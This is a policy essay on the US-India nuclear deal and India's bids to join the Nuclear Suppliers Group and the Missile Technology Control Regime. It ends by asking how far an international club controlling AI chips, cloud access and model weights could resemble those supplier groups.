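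*Fissile Materials in South Asia and the Implications of the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) estimates how much extra weapon-grade plutonium India could make in its uninspected heavy-water power reactors if imports eased its uranium shortage. Operators normally leave fuel in the reactor for a long time to get the most electricity from it, which makes the plutonium that builds up less suitable for bombs. Removing the fuel early yields weapon-grade plutonium but uses much more uranium for each unit of electricity, so a uranium shortage discourages it.

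A minister told parliament in March 2026 that India had imported 18,842.6 tonnes of uranium from 2008–09 to 2024–25, according to Daily Excelsior's *India imported over 18,842 MTs of uranium from 2008-09 to 2024-25*. Indian mines supply the uninspected heavy-water reactors, whose needs the government called "adequately met" in 2022, as World Nuclear News' *Indian minister provides uranium, construction updates* reports. So imported uranium has replaced Indian uranium in the inspected reactors, as the critics predicted. It is harder to tell whether India has used the Indian uranium this saved to make more bombs.

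The estimates of warheads by SIPRI for January 2009 and by Kristensen and Korda for January 2026 allow a rough comparison with Pakistan:

| | January 2009 | January 2026 | Approximate increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 60–70 | about 190 | 125 |
| Pakistan | 60 | about 170 | 110 |

India's and Pakistan's arsenals have both nearly tripled. Pakistan had no exemption, so if imported uranium had greatly sped up India's programme, India's arsenal should have grown faster than Pakistan's. The comparison is imperfect because Pakistan builds partly in response to India and may have built faster because of the deal. India also has a reason unrelated to fuel for wanting more warheads, since it has been investing in longer-range missiles that seem to be meant for China.

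The plutonium estimates also suggest that India has not used its power reactors much for weapons. An appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter puts its stock of weapon plutonium at about 0.73 tonnes in early 2025. A 220 MW reactor gives off roughly 750 MW of heat, and produces about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat if the operators remove the fuel early. Running 70% of the time, it would make about 170 kg a year:

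750 × 0.7 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 172,000 grams

In five years, that one reactor would produce more than India's whole estimated stock. But the estimate relies on outsiders' assumptions about which reactors India uses for weapons, so it does not rule out that India has briefly used a power reactor for that purpose.

India also has a much larger stock of unsafeguarded plutonium, about 11 tonnes (give or take 6), from the spent fuel of its power reactors. India intends it for breeder reactors, and the appendix does not count it as directly available for weapons, but it could be used in them. The IAEA assumes 8 kg of plutonium for one bomb, so 11 tonnes would be enough for more than 1,300. The exemption did not require India to put this stock under inspection or to stop adding to it.

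The uranium shortage was forcing India to choose between electricity and bomb material, and the suppliers relieved the shortage without asking for any limit on bomb material in return. That seems to me the critics' best point, even though the warhead numbers do not show a surge. Some relief might have come anyway, because Russia had supplied fuel for two reactors at Tarapur in 2001 and 2006, but on a far smaller scale.

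The exemption also hindered talks on the bomb material treaty that India had promised to work towards. Pakistan has blocked those talks in Geneva since 2009 and has cited the India deal among its reasons. Pakistan was already worried about India's larger stocks and would probably have resisted anyway, but the exemption strengthened its argument.

### Fuel came quickly, reactors did not

India signed a uranium contract with the French company Areva in 2008, and others with Russian and Kazakh suppliers in 2009 and an Uzbek supplier in 2013. The Government of India says these imports let the inspected reactors run at their "optimum level". Electricity from imported uranium rose from 3,704 million kilowatt-hours in 2009–10 to 39,180 million in 2024–25. Most of this benefit comes from the exemption, because the 1992 rule would have stopped France and Kazakhstan from selling India the fuel.

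Australia, which has about a third of the world's known uranium, took much longer. It had refused to sell to states outside the NPT. In ETV Bharat's *Uranium From Australia Will Boost India's Nuclear Energy Plans* (2026), the former Indian diplomat Amit Dasgupta says a Liberal government was willing to sell after the American deal but its Labor successor initially was not. The Liberals returned to power, and the two countries had a cooperation agreement by 2015. They did not sign the administrative arrangement needed for long-term exports until 9 July 2026, almost eighteen years after Australia joined the consensus for the exemption. By then India had other sellers. In August it agreed a long-term supply framework with Uzbekistan, according to Outlook Business' *India aims to expand nuclear capacity from 8.78 GW currently*. Australian uranium will mainly protect India against losing another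 supplier.

The companies that had hoped to sell reactors did worse. Westinghouse negotiated the outlines of a deal for six, possibly worth more than $20 billion, and the French company EDF signed for six more in 2016, but none of these has been built. Only Russia has gone ahead, at Kudankulam, with a project that began under a 1988 agreement.

The usual explanation is India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010. In most countries with nuclear power, victims of an accident can claim compensation only from the company that runs the plant, even if the manufacturer's equipment was faulty. The Indian law let the operator recover money from a supplier of defective equipment. Parliament's wish to make suppliers pay was understandable, since many Indians remembered the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, where gas from a plant owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide killed thousands,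 and victims received little compensation. But foreign companies did not want a liability that was so hard to insure.

Reactor sales to India faced other obstacles besides the law. The Fukushima accident in 2011 made nuclear power less popular, and Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes serious financial trouble across the American, European and Japanese industries. It adds that unfounded Indian forecasts of a tenfold increase in capacity by 2020 had attracted companies. Even with a friendlier law, these companies might have sold India only a few reactors.

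India finally changed the law in December 2025. The SHANTI Act (Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India) caps suppliers' liability and lets private companies build and run reactors. Maria Korsnick, who heads the American industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, welcomed it in ETV Bharat's *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (2026) and noted that twenty years had passed since the industry's first trade mission after the deal. Draft rules circulated in August 2026 would admit foreign designs that have operated abroad, according to The Express Tribune's *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (2026). India wants about 100,000 MW of nuclear capacity by 2047, more than eleven times what it has now. But reactors take years to build, so even American or French reactors ordered promptly would probably not produce electricity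 until well into the 2030s.

### How far India tied its hands

The Indian critics were right that the country would come to depend on foreign fuel. The inspected reactors, nearly three quarters of its nuclear capacity, run on imports. But nuclear power provides only about 3% of India's electricity, so losing all imported fuel after a nuclear test would cut its electricity supply by roughly 2%. The loss might also come slowly, because India keeps a uranium reserve and Russia has not committed to stopping sales.

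Hibbs (2010), in *Moving Forward on the US India Nuclear Deal*, reached the opposite conclusion to the Indian critics. He thought the deal had damaged the non-proliferation system, partly because India might no longer worry about sanctions if it tested again. On electricity, the figures support him. But India would have more to lose in its relations with the United States, Japan and Australia, which have become much closer since 2005, partly because of the deal. So the deal has probably increased what India would lose by testing, but more through these relationships than through fuel.

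Indian critics could find better support in a rule the NSG adopted in June 2011. The members replaced their call for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants with a list of conditions for buyers, including NPT membership and full-scope safeguards, neither of which India has. Because the 2008 exemption had left these sales under the ordinary guidelines, the members could exclude India without amending the exemption.

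The exemption probably sped this change up, since Rice had promised Congress she would seek such a ban. But some tightening would probably have come anyway, because the group's members had already been discussing it and Washington had long favoured strict export policies. The Congressional Research Service (2014) reports that some members of Congress wanted to go further and make buyers of American nuclear technology give up enrichment and reprocessing. India lost little in practice, because it already had both technologies, but it could no longer say that it had the full cooperation Bush had promised.

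### China's reactors for Pakistan

When China joined the NSG in 2004, it had already sold Pakistan two power reactors at Chashma. It told the other members it would keep supplying fuel for those reactors, but did not say it planned to sell more. In 2010 it announced two more, Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, and claimed they were allowed under an agreement it had made before joining. *A List of Bilateral Civilian Interstate Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* dates the agreement to September 1986 and mentions a 2010 report that it covered four reactors. The United States disputed the claim, and China never showed the group a contract that would support it. By 2017 the members as a group had stopped pursuing the matter. China has since built two larger reactors near Karachi and begun a fifth at Chashma.

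Critics of the exemption often blame it for these sales, and the timing gives them some support. But Pakistani officials said in 2006 that China intended to sell more reactors and would announce the sales only after the Indian-American agreement was in place. China had apparently decided on the sales, then, before the NSG exempted India. It may still have decided after Bush and Singh announced their deal in July 2005, so we can't tell from the Pakistani account what China would have done without that deal.

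China had other reasons to sell. Its state nuclear company wanted to show foreign buyers that it could export reactors, and Pakistan was a close partner that could offer the Chinese navy access to a port. Russia had already used an old agreement to justify selling reactors to India over American objections. I think China would probably have made the sales without the exemption, but the exemption made it harder for other members to object, because they had just set aside the same rule for India.

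Somewhat oddly, by mid-2026 Pakistan, which has no exemption, was running four Chinese reactors ordered since China joined the NSG, while India had not finished any foreign reactor ordered since 2008. Pakistan's imported reactors are also under IAEA safeguards while its weapons plants are not, so its nuclear trade with China looks much like what the exemption permits for India. But Pakistan lacks a choice of sellers and the recognition that came with the exemption.

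### Whether other states wanted the same terms

No state has left the NPT over the exemption, which counts against the more alarming predictions. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, two years before Bush and Singh made their deal. States could still lose faith in the treaty without leaving it, and show this by refusing new obligations. The Non-Aligned states oppose making the additional protocol a condition of supply, but they did so before 2008 too, so the exemption seems to have given them another argument more than it changed their position.

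The demands for equal terms came from the other states that had never joined the treaty. In 2007 Israel suggested criteria that would have let suppliers trade with states outside it, and Pakistan has asked for the same treatment as India from the start. The members have not given either country a formal exemption, although China's sales have given Pakistan part of what it wanted.

Suppliers had a good reason to treat Pakistan differently in 2008, because A. Q. Khan's smuggling network had come to light only a few years earlier. But this doesn't explain why they set no criteria. A condition about past exports would have kept Pakistan out just as well, and Pakistan would have known what it had to fix. Instead, the suppliers exempted India by name, so Pakistan can't qualify for the same exemption by improving its export controls.

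## Who gets full membership, and whether criteria or politics decide

The 2008 exemption let India buy nuclear goods but gave it no vote on the rules for selling them. President Barack Obama backed full NSG membership for India in November 2010, and the two governments planned for India to join the four main supplier groups in sequence. According to Nuclear Intelligence Weekly's *India's Quest for NSG Membership* (2016), the MTCR would come first, then the NSG, and finally the groups for conventional arms and for chemical weapons.

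The plan failed at the NSG, which ended its annual meeting in Seoul on 24 June 2016 without agreeing on India. Three days later, the MTCR (2016) announced that India was its 35th member. The two groups share many members, and both decide by consensus. India's weapons, export laws and objection to the NPT were the same in both cases. But China belonged only to the NSG, and Indian officials blamed its veto for the result there.

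### Italy's objection to the missile bid

India applied to join the MTCR in 2015, and the members considered its application in Rotterdam that October. Davenport (2015), in *India's Bid to Join Missile Regime Fails*, cites an official at the meeting who said Italy blocked India, probably because of a quarrel unrelated to missiles. In February 2012 India had arrested two Italian marines guarding a cargo ship and charged them with killing two Indian fishermen. An Italian foreign minister had already resigned over the affair.

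Italy never formally objected. According to a British official's account of the meeting, relayed by Biswas, an Indian researcher writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the Italian delegate asked for more time to consider the application and didn't mention the marines. Nobody could require him to give a reason. When a group needs everyone's agreement, asking for more time blocks an application as effectively as refusing it, and is easier to reverse.

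Nine other applicants also failed in Rotterdam. Davenport's source said that Russia objected to several eastern European countries, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The MTCR had admitted no new members since Bulgaria in 2004. Biswas quotes an older leaked cable about a possible trade, in which the EU would support Kazakhstan's entry into the Australia Group, which controls chemical and biological exports, and Russia would let the EU countries still outside the MTCR join it. So governments were apparently bargaining over membership well before Italy did.

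India got in through a written procedure. The Dutch chair wrote to the members suggesting that they welcome India, and Italy let the ten-day deadline for objections pass, as The Express Tribune (2016) reports. Because silence counted as consent, Italy could give way without announcing it. But the procedure probably mattered less than the Indian Supreme Court's decision in late May to let the Italian marine still in India go home.

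The deadline for objecting to India's MTCR membership was 6 June, according to King's College London's *This time, no objection to India's MTCR membership* (2016). MTCR members had therefore accepted India more than two weeks before the NSG met in Seoul, and only the paperwork remained. Although the dates of the announcements suggest otherwise, they did not accept India to make up for the NSG's failure to admit it.

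### The deadlock in Seoul

India applied to the NSG in May 2016 with a 300-page document, described in The Wire's *Revealed India's 300 Page Application for NSG Membership* (2016). India argued mainly that it was already a supplier. It had exported 93.6 tonnes of heavy water in five years, with China and the United States among the main customers, and had issued 170 licences for nuclear and related exports in three years. As these exports grew, the members would want India to sell under the same rules as everyone else. India called its non-proliferation record "equivalent" to a member's and avoided mentioning the NPT directly. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Suppliers Consider Indian Bid* (2016) reports that Pakistan applied on 20 May, a few days after its foreign secretary told an American official that it too had the "credentials".

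John Kerry, the US secretary of state, wrote to sceptical governments on 3 June, asking them to "agree not to block consensus on Indian admission" (Kimball, 2016, *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid*). This was a smaller request than asking them to support India. China's ambassador in Vienna in effect replied four days later, in a letter to the group's chair. He called NPT membership "one of the prerequisite factors" for joining and objected to any formal discussion of particular applicants.

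Chinese delegates in Seoul spent five hours on 23 June keeping India's application off the agenda, according to The Wire's *India Stumbles at NSG Door, Blames One Country for Tripping It Up*. The members then talked for three hours that night under a general heading about states outside the NPT. In its public statement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2016) reported only that it had discussed the subject and would continue discussing it.

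Accounts differ on which states opposed India's bid. The Wire's sources counted 38 members in favour, seven or eight that wanted to agree on a process first, and China, which did not want to discuss it at all. Those that wanted a process first included Austria, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand, Turkey and Switzerland, which had promised India its support earlier that month. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Brazil and New Zealand feared special treatment would weaken non-proliferation rules, while Turkey wanted equal treatment for India and Pakistan. Dawn's *India's bid to join NSG hits dead end* adds Russia to the opponents, citing one diplomatic source, but Kimball lists Russia as a supporter.

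The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* later stated that every member except China would have admitted India even though it had not joined the NPT. But Kimball, who ran the association, had reported in 2016 that several delegates told him many members were uneasy about a "politically based" admission, and that some governments which backed India in public had joined China in asking for more consultations. Kimball opposed India's entry, so he had a reason to look for doubters. However, governments also had a reason to sound friendlier to India in public than in a closed meeting, which makes his account more believable than the claim that all 47 other members would have admitted India.

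### China's veto or the tie to the NPT

China's opposition alone was enough to keep India out of the NSG. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* reports that by 2015 China was refusing to support India's entry as long as the United States opposed China's entry into the MTCR. Some NSG participants and senior Indian diplomats saw rivalry with India as the deeper reason. One participant thought India would use NSG membership to argue for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, which China opposes. India might also compete with China one day as a reactor exporter.

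In public, China talked only about the rules. Its chief negotiator in Seoul, Wang Qun, said that the whole group had made NPT membership a "must" and that he hoped India would join the treaty first. India could join the NPT only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so this amounted to asking it to disarm. Wang also overstated the rule, since the published admission factors are not requirements.

The veto does not explain why the members agreed on nothing in the five years before Seoul. They had been discussing Indian membership since 2011, while China's position was still ambiguous. Nuclear Intelligence Weekly argues that membership was harder to settle than the exemption had been because it affected how the group itself worked. The guidelines, for example, treat India as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and members would have had to decide whether that still made sense once India was helping to administer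 them. They also had to decide whether India would remain barred from buying enrichment and reprocessing technology. And they wondered whether a government that had spent decades attacking export controls was "like-minded".

The six countries that The Wire names provide the best evidence that the NPT mattered in its own right. All six also belong to the MTCR, and none of them stopped India from joining it that same month, so they evidently had no general objection to India as a partner in export controls. But the MTCR rests on no treaty, while the NSG has tied its main rule to NPT safeguards since 1992. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand have no nuclear power industries to promote, and they regard the NPT as the basis for everything the NSG does.

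India's next two admissions suggest that China mattered more. India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods, on 7 December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. China belongs to neither. Sanders-Zakre, of the Arms Control Association, reports critics' complaint that Wassenaar's other members had to be in the NPT to join. If the critics are right, Wassenaar's members waived this requirement for India when China had no say. This is limited evidence, though, because the NPT is much less relevant to the goods Wassenaar covers than to nuclear reactors.

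Without China, the remaining doubters would probably have given way. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* suggests that by the end of 2016 American lobbying may have worn down nearly all of them, and in 2008 the last holdouts accepted a waiver they disliked rather than block it alone. China's veto therefore explains better than the NPT why India is still outside. The NPT helps explain why India didn't get in earlier and why China was not alone in objecting in Seoul. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, observed that Beijing dislikes acting alone and that the idea of membership criteria brought it allies. China's harder line also gave other governments room to raise their own worries.

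### What earlier entrants gave up

Neither group has admitted members by a fixed test. In the MTCR's early years, its members concluded that transparent criteria would not be practical, so each applicant negotiated its own terms. The five entrants between 1993 and 2001 that had missile or launcher programmes worth bargaining over negotiated mostly with the United States, which was the main sponsor and the hardest member to satisfy. The times in the table for those five are approximate and are measured from the cancelled programme or the first serious talks.

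| Entrant | Gave up or changed | Kept | Sponsor | Who resisted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, MTCR 1993 | Condor II ballistic missile | Civil space programme | United States | Argentina's air force | 2 years |
| Brazil, MTCR 1995 | Put missile exports under legal control | Satellite launcher and missile work | United States | United States at first | Under 2 years |
| South Africa, MTCR 1995 | Satellite launcher based on a missile | Smaller missiles | United States | United States, until the launcher programme ended | 2 years |
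| Ukraine, MTCR 1998 | Sale of turbines for an Iranian reactor | Scud missiles and missile development | United States | United States at first | 4 years |
| South Korea, MTCR 2001 | Missiles with ranges above 300 km | Missiles up to that range | United States | United States at first | 5 years |
| China, NSG 2004 | Moved to export controls based in law | Fuel supply for its reactors in Pakistan | United States, with reservations | No member in the end | Under 5 months |
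| China, MTCR, refused 2004 | Promised to follow the guidelines | Missile exports that Washington disputed | Some members, unnamed | United States | Still outside |
| India, MTCR 2016 | No missile programme | All its missiles | United States | Italy | 1 year |

Argentina and South Africa gave up whole missile programmes to join the Missile Technology Control Regime. Brazil, Ukraine and South Korea were admitted without having to stop developing offensive missiles, because the United States and other members interpreted the guidelines generously for political reasons. India kept nuclear-armed missiles with ranges of thousands of kilometres. What an applicant had to give up seems to have depended less on how dangerous its missiles were than on how much the United States wanted it as a partner. Ukraine and South Korea could also point to a threatening neighbour, which Argentina could not.

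China's two applications in 2004 had different outcomes within five months. Lucas's *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes Beijing's commitment to replace administrative export controls with law-based ones. On 25 May, days before the NSG accepted it, China announced fines on two companies for breaking its missile export rules. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies says this was the first time China had publicly punished exporters in this way. American officials called the NSG application a positive step but, as the Arms Control Association reported, still worried about what China was selling.

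China had more difficulty joining the MTCR. Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* urged members to admit China despite years of American sanctions on its missile sales. The members turned China down in October 2004. The Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (2004) reports that the United States had imposed sanctions on eight more Chinese companies weeks earlier, and that an American official said of China's standards, "They're not there yet". SpaceNews reports that the members avoided the subject at their 2005 meeting. In 2006, alleged exports to Iran were still a key obstacle, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Control Regime Focuses on Iran, NK*.

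There was a reasonable case for treating the two applications differently, since the complaints were mostly about missiles. But the refusal gave China a grievance against the United States, and China had a veto in the NSG. Eleven years later, it used the grievance to justify the veto. The members who turned China down in 2004 probably didn't consider how their decision might hurt a future applicant to a different group.

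### Published criteria or case-by-case judgement

China had said as early as 2006 that it preferred criteria to an exception for India, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Suppliers Still Split on U.S.-Indian Deal*. After Seoul, it got the NSG to start with criteria. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *NSG Launches Two-Step Intergovernmental Process* (2016) describes a procedure in which members would first agree on a formula for all states outside the NPT and only then consider individual applications.

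Pakistan has the most to gain from published criteria, because a government that still refused it would have to say which condition it had failed. Batool argues Pakistan's case on this basis in *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access*, asking for technical tests such as export laws and safeguards. She concedes that Pakistan's past illicit transfers still influence how some members see it. With criteria, members could also ask for commitments in return for admission. If they made signing the CTBT a condition, India and Pakistan would each have a new reason to sign.

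India wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to judge it on merit. Krepon points out that merit needs a standard too. Instead of requiring NPT membership, he would ask whether an applicant's conduct supports the treaty's aims, for example by signing the CTBT or allowing talks on a ban on bomb material. If good export controls were enough, Pakistan and India could both qualify while building more bombs.

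The argument for judging applicants case by case rests on the NSG's purpose, which is to get every significant supplier to follow its guidelines. India can make nearly everything a power reactor needs, but any test strict enough to satisfy Austria would keep it out. A loose test might oblige the members to admit Pakistan despite A. Q. Khan's smuggling. Governments can weigh a history like that more sensibly if they aren't bound by a checklist. They can also consider an applicant's size, which matters a good deal to a group that controls supply.

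Politics would still affect admission under agreed criteria, because each member would judge for itself whether an applicant had met them and could still refuse. Governments can also demand criteria to delay a decision. China wanted a formula open to every state outside the NPT, but it also insisted that the formula not weaken the treaty, and in Seoul it had told India to join the treaty first. China would have to relax its position before any formula could satisfy it.

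Still, case-by-case judgement leaves applicants open to what Italy did and gives them little idea what to improve. A list of criteria would have helped a little, but Italy could have asked for more time under any list. A duty to give reasons would have made delay harder, because Italy would have had to defend holding up a missile agreement over a criminal case.

### Grossi's nine terms

After the Seoul meeting, Rafael Grossi of Argentina, the NSG's outgoing chair and later head of the IAEA, took on the task of finding a formula for membership. The members were still "deeply divided" in October 2016, according to Williams (2016), but Kerry hoped to get India in by the end of the year. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Suppliers Discuss Membership* (2016) reports that several members said in November that applicants should have to sign the CTBT.

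Grossi circulated a two-page draft on 6 December and gave the members six days to comment. The Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* (2016) reproduces its nine terms. A state outside the NPT would have to:

- separate its civil plants from its military ones, and declare all current and future civil plants to the IAEA;
- have a safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force for the civil plants;
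- keep imported items, and anything derived from them, out of uninspected plants;
- commit itself not to test, and describe its plans for supporting the CTBT;
- support disarmament and the peaceful use of nuclear energy;
- join a consensus of all the other members on any later applicant from outside the NPT.

The Arms Control Association objected that India had already promised all this in 2008, so the group would gain nothing in return for membership. That is nearly right, although a commitment to the group not to test would have been slightly firmer than a voluntary moratorium. But the penalty for testing was vague. Members would consult, and might suspend trade or end the state's membership. Since they decide by consensus, India might have been able to veto its own expulsion. Japan had just obtained better terms in its own November agreement with India, which would end nuclear cooperation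 if India tested.

The CTBT term was weaker still. Every NSG member had signed the treaty, but an applicant would only have to describe its intentions. Even if India had signed, the treaty would have let it withdraw if its supreme interests were at stake. Because India still refused to sign and Washington was reluctant to insist, the sceptics found it hard to present the draft at home as a gain.

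Pakistan objected for a different reason. Membership would not have lifted the ban on selling nuclear goods to a state without full-scope safeguards, so Pakistan would have needed a separate exemption, which India already had, before it could buy anything. The same entry terms would have left the two countries with very different access to the market. Pakistan's Foreign Ministry said in late December that nobody had shown it the document, but that the reported terms were "clearly discriminatory", according to the Arms Control Association's *Export Group Mulls Membership Terms* (2017). Dawn's *Pakistan rejects new formula for NSG membership* reports that Pakistan again asked for non-discriminatory criteria.

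The last term addressed the danger that India would join first and then keep Pakistan out. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* reports that Grossi got India to agree in principle not to do this. However, the commitment would have bound India only once every other member had agreed to admit Pakistan, so a friendly government could have blocked Pakistan on India's behalf. Even so, this was more than the MTCR had asked of India, which can veto a Pakistani application there and has apparently made no promise not to.

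The members discussed the draft in Vienna in mid-December without reaching agreement, and Obama left office a month later.

### India's bid in 2026

India is still seeking support for its membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Australia "reiterated its strong support" in a joint statement on 9 July 2026 (quoted in NDTV Profit, *Uranium Trade, Defence, Maritime Security And Critical Minerals*, 2026). The uranium export arrangement signed at the same summit (also covered in Business Standard, *India, Aus deepen energy ties, operationalise civil nuclear cooperation*) does not depend on India joining the group.

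Slovakia was more careful, reaffirming only a "constructive approach" to Indian membership in a joint statement during Prime Minister Narendra Modi's visit in June 2026, according to India Gazette. The outlet nevertheless describes this as support. In the same statement, Slovakia backed a permanent Security Council seat for India without hedging. The softer wording on membership may be diplomatic habit, but it leaves Slovakia free to ask for criteria or further commitments.

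Neither statement changes much, because neither country was among the known objectors in Seoul. Indian media reported in 2022 that China was moving towards support, but Batool writes that it remains opposed. She advises readers to ignore announcements and watch for measurable steps, such as better export controls and more plants under safeguards. India has already taken quite a few of these steps, but none would meet a demand that it join the NPT.

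China's application to the MTCR is also still open, according to NTI. Since June 2016 India has had a veto over it, just as China has one over India's entry into the NSG. In theory, the two could agree to let each other in. But the United States would also have to accept China into the MTCR, which it has refused to do since 2004 because of what Chinese companies sell.

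## How far an AI club would resemble the supplier groups

India bargained with groups whose members had goods it could not easily get elsewhere. No such club of states exists for advanced AI, although the United States already licenses exports of the chips companies use to train and run AI models. How closely a future club could follow the NSG or the MTCR depends mostly on what its members could withhold and for how long.

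### What a club could control

Very few companies make the most advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, dominates their design, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates their production, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. A club could refuse to sell an outsider chips or the machines needed to make them. American law tries to do both. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) covers chipmaking equipment as well as chips, and reaches some goods made abroad with American technology.

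A state that owns no chips can still rent computing power from a data centre in another country, so a club might also control cloud access. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), American officials advised until recently that export rules did not cover such rentals, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

Members could also stop their companies from exporting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. But copying weights is easy and leaves the original in place, so a single leak could permanently end the control.

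Lastly, governments could require developers to get permission before they train a very large model. This would go well beyond what the supplier groups do, since the NSG's guidelines apply to members' exports and not to their own reactors.

### Chips in exchange for compliance

The best argument for comparing an AI club to the NSG is that AI chips also have few suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the NSG's dual-use goods, but only one to three companies at many steps in the AI chip supply chain. A club would therefore need the agreement of only a few governments. The temptation to undercut another supplier, as in the earlier two-supplier example, mostly disappears when only one company can make the product.

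The same concentration would give an AI club an unusual membership, made up mostly of customers. India could tell the NSG that it was already a supplier, but hardly any state could say the same about advanced chips.

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a bargain for those customers. Each state would regulate the largest training runs on its territory. Developers would have to tell their government before starting one, assess the risks, protect the weights from theft and let independent testers examine the model. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set common standards and check that states met them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", a state without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. Suppliers would enforce this by giving each chip an identity number, entering it in a registry and letting auditors randomly check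 where the chip had gone.

This is closer to the 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards than to membership of the NSG, which doesn't entitle anyone to goods. Belfield's agency would also have a duty to spread the benefits of AI, such as by helping states with skills and computing infrastructure. That would answer in advance part of the charge that the club is a cartel. But the scheme could run into the problem India posed in 2006. If a state opened its commercial data centres to auditors but kept its military ones closed, suppliers would have to decide whether that was enough.

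Critics of an "IAEA for AI" say that governments do not agree on the danger, that AI is intangible software, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that testing new models will produce evidence about the danger, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. He accepts that a finished model is intangible but says training one takes physical infrastructure. If past trends continue, the largest training run in 2030 will use about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Its data centre would draw around 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. Few companies could pay for such a run, and it would be very hard to hide.

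All of this assumes that better models will keep needing more computing power. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if that stopped being true, or if developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

### The case against the comparison

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues the opposite. It calls the nuclear system "essentially an export cartel" and says the system works because nobody can get plutonium or enriched uranium except from its members. AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, Chinese companies can eventually learn to make them, and better software gets more out of each one. Export controls also encourage buyers to look for substitutes, so on this view the controls gain a government little more than time.

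The contrast with uranium is less sharp than the article suggests. India had its own uranium and plutonium, but the NSG's members did manage to withhold enrichment and reprocessing plants, which are hard to build. Chipmaking machines are the closest equivalent to these plants, and the nuclear comparison works well for them. It works less well for chips, which companies sell in large numbers, and badly for model weights.

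The evidence of smuggling has grown since the article appeared. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* counts roughly six American prosecutions. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of Super Micro, a server maker, of sending $510 million of Nvidia-powered servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia and using dummy servers to fool inspectors. In August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged several people over another 74 servers, worth about $40 million. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smuggling was happening, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

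US export licences have probably mattered more to China's chip supply than the smuggling that Washington has prosecuted. At the price in the Taiwanese case, $510 million would buy about 940 servers, or some 7,500 chips if each held eight. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The approved chips were less powerful than Nvidia's best, and buyers may not have taken them all. Prosecutors also surely miss much of the illegal trade. Still, China's supply seems to have depended at least as much on American policy as on failures to enforce it.

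AI Frontiers' point that AI has many uses seems harder to answer. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and most governments can do without it. AI is useful in banking, logistics, medicine and much else, so an outsider that could not buy chips would lose far more than one that could not buy a reprocessing plant. The article proposes working instead through bodies that already regulate particular uses, such as those for aviation and medicines.

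Belfield would regulate only the few largest training runs, which 5 to 10 companies in the world can attempt. This meets the objection as far as regulation goes. But he would penalize states that stay outside by banning them from importing advanced chips, which companies also need to run ordinary services for large numbers of people. The ban would hurt a hospital in a country without a certified system even if nobody there wanted to train a dangerous model.

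### What a head start is worth

Even one old-fashioned nuclear bomb changes a country's position in the world, whereas a slightly outdated AI model is only slightly less useful than the newest one. Outsiders can also get such models free, because some developers publish their weights. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that these open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that is right, a club that controlled only access to models would give its members a head start of about four months. India, by comparison, needed some twenty years to replace the Russian engine technology.

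Getting a better model four months earlier would make little difference for many purposes; a tax office, for example, could wait. It could matter a great deal in computer security, where an attacker with the better model might find flaws before the defenders do. A state might therefore want to join an AI club mainly for protection, and less for the economic benefits.

The lag could also change. Developers may stop publishing their best models if those models become too dangerous or too profitable to give away. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have recently released strong models, and an analyst quoted in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) says that Chinese developers still train on cutting-edge Nvidia chips. If he is right, effective controls on those chips might also slow the development of open models, which would make membership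 worth more.

Access to chips would keep much of its value however short the lag became. A government can download a model in a day, but it needs large data centres to run that model for millions of people. A club that wanted lasting influence over outsiders would do better to control chips and chipmaking machines than models.

### Checking how chips are used

IAEA inspectors can measure the nuclear material that enters and leaves a plant. An inspector who finds a chip where it is supposed to be learns much less, because anybody could have been using it remotely. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told AFP that Nvidia's chips could sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

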